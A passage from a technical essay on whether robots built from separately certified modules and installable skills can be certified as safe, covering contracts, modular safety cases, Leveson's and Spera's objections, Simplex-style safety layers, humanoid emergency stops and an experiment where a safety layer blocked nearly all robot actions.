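One objection to all these methods is that a resolver is itself a feature and can interact with the others. Zave and colleagues give an example involving a door lock. When a resident drives home, hands-free entry sends a request to unlock the front door for three minutes. A squirrel behind the house has already triggered intruder defence, which has a higher priority, so the door stays locked. The resident walks round to the back, sees the squirrel and goes in there. When the alarm clears, the request to unlock is still on the coordinator's list, so the front door unlocks with nobody there. Hands-free entry and intruder defence both worked correctly, and the fault is in how the coordinator handles an overridden request.

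Raghavan and colleagues' resolver made a car alternately speed up and slow down to keep it between its neighbours. On the hotel robot, repeated switching like this could spill the coffee even if each command was gentle enough for the tray.

Zave and colleagues' remedy for the lock is to tell each feature whether its request is in force. A feature that acts for a person should cancel any request that loses, so that the request cannot take effect later. This works, but it gives feature developers one more rule to follow.

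A maker can examine a few fixed resolvers more thoroughly than a growing collection of features. Bocovich and Atlee's 24 features form 276 pairs but need only six resolvers. They proved that each resolver always produces exactly one result if its rule meets certain conditions. Zave and colleagues used an automated checker to examine their coordinator in every case with up to three features, three priorities, three settings and six incoming requests.

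The reply is convincing about the amount of work, but less so about safety. The proofs show that a resolver reaches a decision and follows its rule, but not that the rule is good. A mistake in a resolver also affects every feature that uses it.

### Safe for one variable, unsafe for the robot

The other objection is that a sensible rule for one variable may be dangerous for the whole machine. In Raghavan and colleagues' simulation, choosing the lowest acceleration led to a rear collision because the rule took no account of the car behind. Averaging has a similar weakness. If one module steers the example robot to the left of a guest and another steers it to the right, the average steers it straight towards the guest.

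Zibaeenejad and colleagues let resolvers share results. Their steering resolver passes its planned angle to the speed resolver, which calculates how fast the car can go without exceeding a sideways acceleration of 1.176 m/s². In a simulated bend, sudden changes in steering still pushed the car past that limit, and only then did the speed resolver slow it down. Information can flow in only one direction between resolvers, so if two variables depend on each other, engineers have to write one resolver for both or calculate one variable from an out-of-date value of the other. Zibaeenejad and colleagues tested only one linked pair and acknowledge that the approach needs more evaluation.

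Raghavan and colleagues' method judges commands by their effect on the whole vehicle, and it also treats commands to different variables as conflicting if both variables affect the same quantity. This should catch more interactions, but only those that pass through quantities in the model.

A resolver that handles one variable at a time would miss the door failure. The protective stop permits the reversing, and only the door-opening skill commands the gripper, so the resolvers receive no conflicting commands. A resolver that predicts outcomes could detect the danger, but it would need the same model of the door and the same extra requirement that a model checker needs.

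## Whether safe modules add up to a safe robot

A large store offers too many possible selections of skills for anyone to test them all. Modular certification would avoid this by having an assessor check each module once. The robot's maker would then infer that a robot built from assessed modules is safe. This inference has three premises.

1. Each module meets its own requirement as long as certain stated assumptions hold.
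2. Those assumptions still hold when the other modules are present.
3. If every module meets its requirement, the robot is safe.

The conclusion follows if all three are true, so the dispute is about whether they are true of real robots.

In *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, Kelly (2001) explains why the alternatives are unattractive for aircraft electronics in which many functions share a few computers. A maker could write a safety case for every possible configuration, but that costs too much for all but the smallest systems. It could instead write one for a single configuration and start again after each change, but that defeats the purpose of a modular design. The maker of a robot with a skill store has the same two choices.

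### Contracts

A contract states what a module assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees when the assumptions hold. Let A be the assumption, G the guarantee and M the module's behaviour. The module satisfies its contract if

M ∧ A ⊨ G

which means that G holds whenever the module runs in surroundings that satisfy A. If A is false, the module may do anything without breaking its contract.

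A module's surroundings include the other modules. To combine two modules with contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂), engineers look for an assumption A about everything outside the pair that meets two conditions:

- A ∧ G₂ ⊨ A₁ (the second module's guarantee helps to secure the first module's assumption)
- A ∧ G₁ ⊨ A₂ (and the other way round)

If the reasoning is sound, the pair has its own contract, with assumption A and guarantee G₁ ∧ G₂. Engineers can then add a third module in the same way, without looking inside the first two.

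The reasoning can go wrong because it is circular. In the simplest form of the rule, which Rushby gives in *Compositional Certification*, one program guarantees P if its environment ensures Q, another guarantees Q if its environment ensures P, and together they guarantee both. Suppose a robot's arm will eventually move out of the way if the wheels eventually move, and the wheels will eventually move if the arm does. If each waits for ever for the other, both contracts hold because their assumptions are false, but neither guarantee is met.

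Guarantees that something never happens are easier to handle. If each module's guarantee holds for at least one step longer than the other's has held, neither guarantee can be the first to fail. Rules that avoid the trap also exist for other kinds of guarantee, and proof-checking software has verified at least one of them.

Some contracts cannot be combined. Klein, Prehofer and Rumpe (2014), in *Feature Specification and Refinement with State Transition Diagrams*, call two features conflicting if each can extend the existing system but no implementation satisfies both. Engineers then have to revise a specification and anything that relied on the old version.

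### A contract for the braking conflict

The example robot's braking conflict is of this kind. From 1.0 m/s, no software can stop the robot within 0.5 m while braking at no more than 0.5 m/s². Engineers have to change one of these numbers, and the speed is the easiest to change. The stopping distance is v²/(2a), so with a = 0.5 m/s² the robot can stop within 0.5 m only if it drives at no more than about 0.7 m/s. The tray-carrying skill must guarantee that the robot stays at or below that speed.

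| Module | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Tray carrying | Nothing brakes harder than 0.5 m/s² while the robot carries a drink; the wheel controller obeys the skill's speed limit | The robot drives at no more than 0.7 m/s while it carries a drink |
| Protective stop | The robot drives at no more than 0.7 m/s while it carries a drink | The robot stops within 0.5 m of detecting a person, and brakes at no more than 0.5 m/s² while it carries a drink |

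Each module guarantees something the other must assume. At 0.7 m/s, the robot stops in 0.49 m without spilling the coffee.

This calculation leaves out reaction time. If braking starts after a delay t, the condition becomes vt + v²/(2a) ≤ 0.5. A delay of 0.1 seconds lowers the speed limit to about 0.66 m/s, and a delay of 0.25 seconds lowers it to about 0.59 m/s.

With the repair, the robot takes about 43% longer to travel a long corridor when it is carrying a drink. If the hotel's lift holds its doors open just long enough for a robot travelling at 1.0 m/s, somebody has to change the lift's timing as well. The tray-carrying skill does not drive the wheels, so it can meet its contract only if the wheel controller applies the skill's limit to the route planner's commands. The contracts assume that it does, and the maker has to establish this by testing the wheel controller.

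In return, the maker can replace either module with any other that satisfies the same contract. A skill store could compare contracts before installation and reject a skill whose contract requires carrying drinks at 1.0 m/s.

### Concorde's tyres and aircraft software

John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, made the best-known case for modular certification. In *Modular Certification*, Rushby (2001) began with the objection that regulators certify an aeroplane as a whole, then asked whether a supplier could instead certify a component once and reuse the result in several aircraft.

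Rushby's counterexample is the tyres on Concorde. In normal operation, the tyres affect the rest of the aircraft through the wheels and through the heat they give off after take-off. Engineers can list both effects and set requirements for them. But a tyre that disintegrates can pierce the fuel tanks in the wing. No list of normal interfaces includes that path, and the hazard might not exist on an aircraft with its tanks elsewhere. Rushby concluded that modular certification "in its most general form, is infeasible."

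Rushby then defended a narrower version, in which the aircraft is fixed and the modules are programs that share its computers. Each program's developer certifies it for that aircraft, using assumptions about the other programs. He thought this could work under three conditions.

The shared platform must partition programs so that a faulty one cannot corrupt another's memory, take its processor time or block its messages. A faulty program can then harm others only by sending bad data or doing its own job wrongly.

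Contracts between software modules should cover failure as well as normal operation. For example, the software for a thrust reverser, which helps slow an aircraft after landing, may use data from the engine controller, but it must check that the data is recent and respond safely if the data stops.

Rushby requires that a failure in one module not set off a domino effect. He grades guarantees by level, with 0 for normal operation and higher numbers for more serious failures. If a module's internal faults are at level i or better, and its neighbours deliver guarantees at level i or better, the module must also deliver a guarantee at level i or better.

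The last condition would be useful on a robot. Suppose part of the example robot's laser scanner fails, and the protective stop makes a controlled, level 1 response by limiting the speed to 0.1 m/s. If the route planner then misclassifies the slow progress as no progress and reverses the robot, the protective stop's sensible response to a fault has caused a worse failure in the route planner.

Rushby also advises that no component should control another's progress. ROS services make it easy to break this rule. If the tray-carrying skill calls a service on the arm's node to check whether the gripper is closed and waits for the reply, a crash in the arm's node can freeze the skill too. It would be safer for the arm's node to publish its state regularly and for the skill to treat an old message as a fault.

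### Paths through the physical robot

The premise that a module's assumptions still hold when other modules are present is much better supported for computing resources than for physical effects. Rushby's rule for combining programs holds only if the programs interact solely through explicit mechanisms such as shared variables. In *Compositional Assurance*, Rushby distinguishes two ways this condition can fail. Unintended interfaces arise from shared resources and faults, and partitioning is meant to remove them. Overlooked interfaces include those through the "plant", the physical equipment that the software controls.

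On the example robot, partitioning could stop the door-opening skill from taking processor time that the person-detection software needs, but it could not stop the arm from shifting the robot's weight or the tray from blocking the laser scanner. Engineers have to write these physical effects into the contracts as limits on quantities such as width, centre of mass and field of view.

A robot's maker can do this for the quantities it thinks of. But the BMW experts in Vogelsang and Fuhrmann's study were unaware of many dependencies in their own company's car. Skill developers would also have to describe physical effects on robots they did not build. Rushby considers an aircraft with a fixed configuration, which avoids much of this difficulty because everyone can study the same machine.

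The difficulty was growing even in aviation. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) identified increasing interaction and integration as the main source of new problems for certifiers.

### Modular safety cases

Kelly proposed dividing the safety case along the same lines as the system. Each part of the safety case has an interface that lists the claims it supports, the evidence it uses, the context in which its argument holds and the claims it needs from other parts. When two parts fit together, engineers record the match in a contract.

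They also have to check that the contexts agree. In Kelly's example, one argument assumes an operating temperature of 10–20°C and another assumes 20–30°C. Each argument may be sound, but the only temperature both cover is 20°C, so together they support almost nothing. The example robot could have the same problem if the tray-carrying argument assumed level floors and a new skill took the robot up ramps.

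Critics objected that a modular safety case cannot deal with the behaviour of the whole system. Kelly responded by giving interactions a separate argument. His simplest example has a top-level argument, one argument for each of two applications, and a fourth for the interactions between them. Dividing the safety case this way makes it possible to estimate how far a change will spread.

| Change in Kelly's example | Arguments to revise | A similar change to the example robot |
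|---|---|---|
| A developer rewrites one application but keeps its promises to the others | That application's own | A new tray-carrying version still limits the speed to 0.7 m/s |
| The application now interacts differently with the other one | Its own and the interaction argument | The tray-carrying skill starts to hold the tray out to one side |
| New memory management creates new ways for applications to interact | Most or all of them | The maker moves every module onto one computer |

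The first row covers replacing a skill with another that provides the same guarantees. This is the best case for modular certification because engineers can justify leaving most of the safety case unchanged. Adding a skill is harder because the interaction argument has to cover the new combinations of modules, of which the door-opening skill creates seven. Engineers can use Kelly's method to see where that work belongs, but they still have to do it themselves.

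The independence of the modules' safety arguments also depends on the modules not interfering with each other. Bate and Kelly (2003) stress that modular arguments need a system designed from the start to prevent such interference, so a manufacturer cannot add this property by reorganising the safety documents.

### Assessing a part before the car exists

The car industry already assesses parts without knowing which vehicle they will go into. ISO 26262, its standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, calls such a part a safety element out of context. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) describes the procedure. A supplier would normally receive safety goals, a system design and operating conditions from the carmaker. Without them, the supplier makes justified assumptions, derives the part's safety requirements from those, and designs and validates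 the part to meet them. The part's "assumptions of use" describe what the part requires of the final vehicle, including its timing.

A supplier could sell the example robot's protective stop on these terms. Its assumptions of use might include a top speed, a minimum braking force and an unobstructed view for the scanner. The robot's maker would have to show that all three hold in the finished robot. Installing a skill that blocks the scanner's view would violate the last assumption, even if the protective stop had not changed.

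This practice is good evidence that separate assessment is commercially workable, but weaker evidence that the assessed parts are safe together. That question is the hardest, and the assessment leaves it to whoever builds the vehicle. *Systematic application of ISO 26262 on a SEooC*, a paper by researchers at the carmaker Stellantis and the University of York, also argues that the standard lacks a systematic process for such elements. When a hotel installs a skill by itself, no integrator checks the assumptions behind the assessment unless the store or the maker takes on that role.

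### Leveson's objection

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson, who developed the hazard analysis method STPA, calls safety an emergent property, one that exists only at the level of the whole system. Engineers can measure a valve's reliability in isolation, because reliability is the probability that the valve meets its specification under given conditions. But a claim about the valve's safety is meaningless without reference to the plant around it, because safety "can be determined only in the context of the whole."

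Leveson's main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. Its landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during descent. This noise was expected, but the software's developers had been told that such signals meant the spacecraft had landed, so the software shut down the engines and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements. She calls this a component interaction accident rather than a component failure accident, and argues that making either part more reliable would not have prevented it.

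Leveson still holds that components do not possess safety. In *Safety-III* (2026), a paper on healthcare, she compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places. DNV, itself a certification company, takes the same position on components in *Safety assurance of complex systems Part 1*.

Leveson is right that a certificate reading "this skill is safe" would mean little. But a contract states only that the skill will behave in a specified way under specified conditions. This is closer to what she calls reliability, which she accepts engineers can assess in isolation. The Mars Polar Lander failure can also be described in terms of contracts. The software assumed that a signal from the legs meant the lander had touched down, but the legs could produce that signal without a landing. Comparing contracts could have exposed the mismatch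 if someone had written down both the software's assumption and the possibility of false signals.

Her objection is much stronger against the premise that modules that meet their requirements make a safe robot. In the door failure, the three modules can injure a guest even if all their assumptions are true, because no requirement covered the door closing.

Leveson proposes starting from hazards and deriving constraints on the parts and their interactions. In her example, the hazard is that train doors close while a passenger is in the doorway, and the resulting constraint is that a closing door must detect obstructions and reverse. For the example robot, the constraint would be that it never lets go of a door while somebody may be in the door's path. Engineers could divide this constraint between two modules. The door-opening skill would guarantee to keep hold of the door, and the planner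 would guarantee not to reverse the robot in the meantime.

Those two guarantees are ordinary contracts, so Leveson's method is compatible with modular certification once somebody has identified the hazard. But the planner was finished and installed on the robot before the new skill was added. A new skill can therefore create requirements for old modules, and assessing the skill alone would not reveal which modules have to change.

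### A theorem about combining capabilities

Spera's *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) states the objection mathematically. The model consists of capabilities and rules, and each rule specifies which capabilities together produce another. The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is the set obtained by applying the rules to A until they add nothing new. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capabilities.

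The theorem is that two safe sets of capabilities can have an unsafe union. The proof is an example with three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden and the only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. Neither u₁ nor u₂ can produce f alone, so the sets {u₁} and {u₂} are both safe, but their union is unsafe.

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

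Two safe sets of capabilities can have an unsafe union only if some rule needs more than one capability. If every rule needed only one, one of the two sets could already produce anything their union could, so the union would be safe too. If the rule in the example needed three capabilities, every pair would be safe and only the full set would be unsafe, much as in the door failure.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematical fact is not new. Researchers had long known of it in formal logic and in models of concurrent systems, and security specialists had studied how harmless permissions combine into dangerous ones. He presents his contribution as applying the fact to AI systems built from separate capabilities.

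The theorem proves that no general rule lets a certifier conclude that modules are safe together just because each is safe alone. One counterexample is enough to prove this, and the example robot's braking conflict would also have worked. The theorem does not show that dangerous combinations are common, or that a particular robot contains one. It also does not invalidate contracts, which require engineers to check each module's assumptions against the other modules' guarantees.

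Spera's stronger claim, that better component design cannot fix the problem, does not follow for robots. His model treats the rules as fixed, but engineers can often remove one. For example, designing the planner never to reverse while the arm is holding a door removes the rule that causes the door failure.

Other parts of the model also fit robots poorly. In the model, every subset of a safe set is safe, so removing a capability can never create a danger, but removing the protective stop from the example robot can. The model also doesn't represent speed or timing, although the braking conflict occurs at 1.0 m/s but not at 0.6 m/s.

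Spera's data come from software agents. He examined 900 records of tasks that required several software tools and found that 42.6% contained a step needing two or more capabilities at once. This suggests that joint dependencies are common in such software, but most of them are presumably how the tools are meant to work. As Spera notes, the figure does not show that any safety incident occurred. (The rest of the paper needs care. It also claims that the gain from adding capabilities has diminishing returns, but in the three-capability example u₁ and u₂ add one capability each when added separately to an empty set, and three when added together.)

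### Learned modules without specifications

A module's contract must state what the module guarantees. Many robot modules now contain learned models, and developers often use machine learning because they cannot specify the right answer. In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) argue that this lack of specifications undermines the usual way of reasoning about software one part at a time.

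A program that calculates taxes might have one module for income, one for deductions and one for the final report. Each module's output is either right or wrong for a given input, so engineers can find the faulty module, and correcting it never makes the whole program less correct. In a system that writes captions for photographs, by contrast, one model detects objects, a second writes 500 possible sentences about them, and a third chooses the best sentence.

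In one case, the system described a photograph as "a blender sitting on top of a cake", though there was no blender in it. The detector had reported one with low confidence, the language model had written an odd sentence about it, and the ranking model had chosen that sentence despite the low confidence. All three models contributed to the error, and none had a specification that would show which was at fault.

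The other case is more worrying for certification because correcting one module's output made the whole system's result worse. The system's caption said a teddy bear was sitting on a computer, although the photograph showed only a keyboard. Researchers corrected the detector's output by hand, so that it listed the right objects with full confidence. The new caption included a person who was not in the photograph.

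Robots could fail in the same way after an update. Suppose the example robot's old detector overestimates people's width by 10 cm on each side, and the developers trained the route planner on its output. A corrected detector would score higher in every test of the detector alone, so a certifier who compared only the two detectors would approve the change. But the planner would then steer the robot past guests with 10 cm less room.

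A detector's accuracy score does not guarantee how well it will work on a robot. If a detector finds 99% of the people in a set of test images, that figure no longer applies when a tray blocks the bottom of the camera's view, because the detector is then working on different images. The score holds only if the detector's inputs resemble the test images, and this condition is hard to state precisely or to check while the robot is running.

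Learned modules can still have partial specifications. Kästner and colleagues point out that developers usually know some properties that should always hold, even if they cannot define a correct output. They also suggest giving each module clear test cases that it must keep passing whatever else is installed. For example, a developer cannot specify exactly how a learned skill should open every door, but can set a maximum gripping force and arm speed for a safety layer to enforce. So the premise that each module meets its requirement can be true of a learned skill if the requirement is a simple limit, but it is much harder to defend if the requirement is "recognises people".

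### One model instead of many modules

Some developers avoid combining modules by training a single end-to-end model, which turns sensor readings directly into motor commands. Kästner and colleagues note that people divide software into modules because they can think about only so much at once. Machine learning does not have this limit, so learned systems need not be divided into modules. They mention end-to-end models for captions and self-driving cars but do not test whether these models have fewer interactions.

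A single model removes some kinds of interaction. The wheels receive one command, so two modules cannot compete for them. Developers do not have to connect nodes or agree on message formats, which avoids many of the integration faults that Chen and colleagues found. If the training includes robots carrying drinks past guests, the model may learn to slow down without anyone writing a contract.

Requirements can conflict whether the robot runs on separate modules or a single model. At 1.0 m/s, the physics of braking prevents it from both stopping within half a metre and keeping the coffee in the cup. A single model resolves that conflict somewhere in its trained parameters, but with separate modules, an engineer can at least find the rule that gives the protective stop priority.

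Skills can also affect one another inside the model, where a skill such as opening doors is a feature even if it has no module of its own. Training a neural network on a new task can damage its performance on old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Similarly, Gigliotti and colleagues noted in 2026 that separate skills become less independent when developers retrain them to fit together.

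Feature interactions inside a single trained model are harder to identify than those between modules. Engineers usually test for an interaction by removing one feature to see whether the failure disappears. They cannot do this with a single trained model, because they cannot remove a feature such as door opening without changing the rest of the model. They could train a second model without door opening, but it might differ from the first in other ways too.

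An end-to-end model hides feature interactions from a certifier more than it removes them. With only one module, there are no other modules whose assumptions it could break, but it has to satisfy every requirement on the robot, and nobody has a full specification for it. Adding a skill by further training can change any of the robot's behaviour. In Kelly's scheme, every such change would belong in the last row of the table, where most or all of the safety case needs revision.

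## Certifying a fixed safety layer and testing each new skill

Every skill moves the robot through the same motors, so a maker who cannot check each skill against all the others could instead check the commands sent to the motors. A safety layer sits between the other modules and the motors, checks every command, and can alter or block it. An assessor would certify this layer once. Owners could then add and remove skills freely, since no skill could make the robot do anything that the layer forbids.

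### A trusted controller behind an untrusted one

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. *S3A* (2012) describes the Simplex principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and mentions uses in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics. Simplex has three parts.

- The complex controller does the job well, but nobody has proved it safe.
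- The safety controller may do the job poorly, but engineers have proved that it keeps the machine safe.
- The decision module chooses which controller's commands reach the machine.

The decision module has to switch to the safety controller before anything goes wrong. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, imagine a car travelling at 100 mph two feet from a wall. It has broken no safety rule yet, but no controller can stop it in time. Engineers therefore need to distinguish admissible states from recoverable ones. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines an admissible state as one that currently satisfies all the safety rules, and a recoverable state as one from which the safety controller can keep satisfying them indefinitely.

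Suppose the example robot's safety controller brakes at 1.0 m/s². At speed v and distance d from a person standing still, the state is recoverable if v²/(2 × 1.0) ≤ d. At 1.0 m/s, d must be at least 0.5 m. If the decision module runs every 0.1 seconds, it has to switch at 0.6 m, because the robot can travel another 0.1 m before the next check.

The calculation does not involve the route planner or any skill, which makes Simplex attractive to a certifier. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers need not repeat the safety verification when they change the main controller.

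In their most persuasive example, the untrusted controller is a human. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The recovery did not depend on verifying the pilot, which would have been impossible.

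According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and the safety controller and decision module must run correctly in every control cycle. Some later versions put both on a separate processor. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the method adds to, but does not replace, confidence in the main controller.

### Action filters

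With Simplex, the example robot either follows its planner or brakes. An action filter instead makes the smallest change that keeps the robot safe. If u_des is the command that the planner requests and u_act is the command that the filter sends, the filter solves this problem:

minimise ‖u_act − u_des‖

subject to the robot staying in a chosen set of recoverable states.

The filter passes a safe request through unchanged. If a person is 0.32 m ahead and the robot brakes at 1.0 m/s², the highest speed from which it can still stop in time is √(2 × 1.0 × 0.32) = 0.8 m/s. If the planner requests 1.0 m/s, the filter sends 0.8 m/s instead.

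Engineers can calculate the recoverable states in advance, but this is hard for a machine with many moving parts, and the usual methods leave out many safe states. Engineers can also have the robot continually simulate its emergency manoeuvre and check that it ends somewhere safe. Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer predictions are more sensitive to noise.

The manoeuvre must also end in a safe state. A ground vehicle can usually stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its safe state may be flying in a circle.

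A filter can also chatter, switching rapidly between altering commands and leaving them alone. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) gives this as one reason to choose Simplex, but adds that Simplex depends on finding a switching rule that is safe without intervening too often.

### Guardrails for robots run by foundation models

Many newer robots use foundation models, large neural networks trained on broad data, to interpret instructions and plan tasks. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* argues by elimination that such robots need a separate safety layer that no command can bypass.

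1. Training the model to behave safely improves its typical behaviour, but leaves nothing to block a dangerous command when the training fails.
2. A filter on the motors can prevent collisions, but it cannot recognise that handing someone a knife is dangerous in a particular context.
3. A second model that reviews plans might recognise the problem with the knife, but it cannot guarantee physical safety while the robot moves.

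The proposed layer therefore has two gates. A decision gate checks each plan and can reject it or prompt the user for clarification. An action gate then checks each motor command and can alter or block it.

In one of the paper's examples, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children rejects the plan, and the robot freezes, still holding the pan. In the paper's remedy, the two gates cooperate. The action gate keeps the robot 1.0 m from the child instead of the 0.3 m needed to avoid a collision, and the robot slows down and puts the pan somewhere farther away.

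The case rests on examples like this one, not experiments. It is convincing about the need for more than one kind of check, but less helpful for certifying a layer once. An action gate could be a simple filter that engineers verify in advance. A decision gate that can account for hot pans and children probably needs its own foundation model. The paper concedes that such a model may share training data with the one it checks, so both could make the same mistake. This second model may also be slow, in which case the action gate has to act cautiously until the decision gate finishes.

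The paper also recommends that makers update the guardrails as safety requirements change. That is sensible for a household robot, but the layer's certificate may no longer apply after each update.

### The AEROS claim

Qin and colleagues make a stronger claim about central enforcement for the research system AEROS. Its runtime, the software that executes skills, checks each action against a set of policies and blocks it unless it satisfies all of them. They express safety as a condition Φ(s, a) that must always be true of the robot's state s and action a. Because one component enforces Φ, they conclude that it holds "regardless of which ECM provides the skills". ECM is their term for an installable package of skills.

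The claim is right for rules that only concern commands. For example, if every command passes through the runtime, no skill can break a rule that the arm must never receive a speed command above 0.5 m/s.

Rules about the robot's situation are harder to enforce. If the example robot is moving at 1.0 m/s and a person is 0.3 m ahead, blocking the next command does not prevent the collision. Simplex avoids this by acting while the state is still recoverable, but the AEROS formula has no such condition.

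In the experiment behind the claim, Qin and colleagues tested permissions. In each of 100 trials, they sent the runtime 18 kinds of request, including requests to use a forbidden tool or a nonexistent skill. The runtime decided all 1,800 correctly. They describe this as "deterministic by construction", since the rules determine the answers. The result confirms that the code applies its rules, but the experiment didn't test whether those rules prevent harm. The tests used two packages with a total of 12 skills and six rules, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that interactions between complex combinations of skills and changing policies may need more rigorous analysis.

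### Four assumptions behind a fixed layer

The argument for certifying only the safety layer depends on four assumptions.

1. The layer receives every relevant command.
2. Each hazard can be expressed in quantities that the layer measures.
3. A safe state is always reachable.
4. The layer's interventions do not themselves trigger dangerous behaviour.

The door failure satisfies the first assumption. A layer on the example robot would receive both the planner's command to reverse and the door-opening skill's command to let go. But reversing moves the robot away from a person, the skill lets go at every door, and neither command involves high speed or large force. The danger comes from the door's spring and the guest's position, and the layer probably measures neither the spring nor the door's path.

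A rule against reversing while the arm is holding a door would prevent the accident, but the layer would need a way to detect this. The maker could have written a broader rule before the door-opening skill existed, such as never driving while the arm is holding part of the building, but that rule would stop the robot from driving through the doors it opens.

The fourth assumption fails too, since the planner reverses only because the protective stop has correctly halted the robot.

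When the robot is carrying a hot drink, the safety intervention can itself cause an injury, because braking hard to avoid hitting a guest also spills the coffee. If a guest steps out half a metre ahead of the robot at full speed, no command can keep the guest safe from both the collision and the hot coffee.

The layer could enforce the 0.7 m/s speed limit for carrying drinks, but it would have to detect the drink or rely on the skill to report it. If it relies on the skill, an assessor has to certify that part of the skill as well as the layer.

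The third assumption is hardest to satisfy on a robot with two legs, since cutting the power makes it fall.

### How balancing robots stop

A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down, then cuts the power.

Cutting power usually makes a stationary robot arm safe, but it makes a walking humanoid fall. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that the fall may be more dangerous than whatever required the stop. Tech Briefs quotes Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, complaining that the industry lacked even a "big red button" to stop a humanoid.

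Agility Robotics encountered this problem when it added an external safety controller to its humanoid, Digit. The company's *Built for the Real World* reports that Digit fell over if communication with the controller failed, "creating new risks". Agility then put a safety controller inside the robot and added a category 1 stop, so that Digit could come to a controlled stop if communication failed. The onboard controller provides safety functions at performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*.

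That rating concerns how reliably the safety functions work, but the robot also has to stay balanced during a category 1 stop. Simplex relies on a safety controller simple enough to verify. Braking a wheeled robot is fairly simple, but lowering a two-legged robot without toppling it is not. A new skill that lets the robot carry a heavy box can make this harder, because the box shifts the centre of mass and a stop that engineers verified with the robot's hands empty may no longer work.

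Agility unveiled its next model, Digit 5, in September 2026. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the company designed it to work close to people. In *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, Tangermann (2026) describes the robot dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

Kneeling is a promising safe state because a kneeling robot doesn't have as far to fall. But kneeling moves the whole body, which could pull on a door or tip a tray, so engineers would have to check it with each skill that uses the arms.

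Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that the new model should ship in 2027 and that Agility is adding a handheld stop device from FORT Robotics. NVIDIA says Agility is building NVIDIA's safety computer and software into Digit's system for detecting people. Controls, Drives & Automation reports that the two companies will check the robot's safety software and AI components against several standards before final certification by a third party.

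Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* advises users of its legged RBQ robot to allow about 1 m for a safety stop on flat ground, and more on slopes.

ISO 25785-1, a standard for such machines, is still in preparation. It will cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". It was a working draft in June 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute's page *ISO/WD 25785-1*. By mid-2026 it had become a committee draft and ISO had begun consulting on it. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* shows that work on a European edition started in January 2026.

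Once published, the ISO standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover a two-legged hotel robot. A second part, on integrating these robots into finished applications, will follow. China may set standards sooner. 新华网's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) reports that the industry ministry invited comments from 3 to 9 December on plans for mandatory humanoid standards, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety.

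### A safety layer that stopped the robot from working

*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the group behind AEROS, tested both a fixed safety layer and a release gate on six simulated tasks for robot arms. Five tasks needed one arm, and the sixth needed two to put a peg into a hole. The planner stayed the same while the skill modules changed through further training.

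The safety layer applied four checks to every action.

1. It scaled down commands that were too fast.
2. Within 8 cm of the edge of the workspace, it removed any movement outwards.
3. Within 8 cm of a forbidden zone, it replaced the whole action with a command to do nothing.
4. It applied a "force limit", which in fact measured the size of the command and not any force.

To test the layer, Qin and colleagues inserted unsafe commands into 50 attempts at each task, with the layer on and with it off. Some commands were too fast, some pushed the arm towards the edge of the workspace, and others drove it sharply downwards. The simulator counted the resulting violations.

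| Task | Violations, layer off | Violations, layer on | Reduction | Actions replaced with "do nothing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 7,806 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Place an object | 9,165 | 70 | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Stack objects | 10,072 | 0 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Fit a nut on a peg | 8,469 | 152 | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| Place several objects | 8,847 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Peg in hole, two arms | 6,099 | 3,973 | 34.9% | 75.1% |

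With the layer on, the robot completed none of the six tasks, though it committed very few violations in the five single-arm tasks. The last column explains both results. Most of the time, the layer prevented violations by keeping the robot from moving. The forbidden zone was only 10 cm across, but the 8 cm margin on each side made it a 26 cm square in the middle of the area where the arm had to work.

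The second error, in an earlier evaluation, was that the software gave the safety layer a default position instead of the arm's real one. The default was inside the forbidden zone, so the layer blocked every action. Nobody noticed, because that evaluation measured violations, blocked actions and computing time but not completed tasks. The later test used real positions, and the robot still completed no tasks.

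On the two-arm task, the layer had measurements from only the first arm, so it missed violations by the second arm and could not detect forces between the two. This is the simplest way the second assumption can fail.

The zero success rate alone is weak evidence that the layer disabled the robot. Four of the tasks used untrained modules, which would have failed anyway, and the trained module for stacking also failed every attempt without the layer. Only the two-arm task ever succeeded without the layer, in one of 50 attempts (2.0%). The share of actions the layer discarded is stronger evidence.

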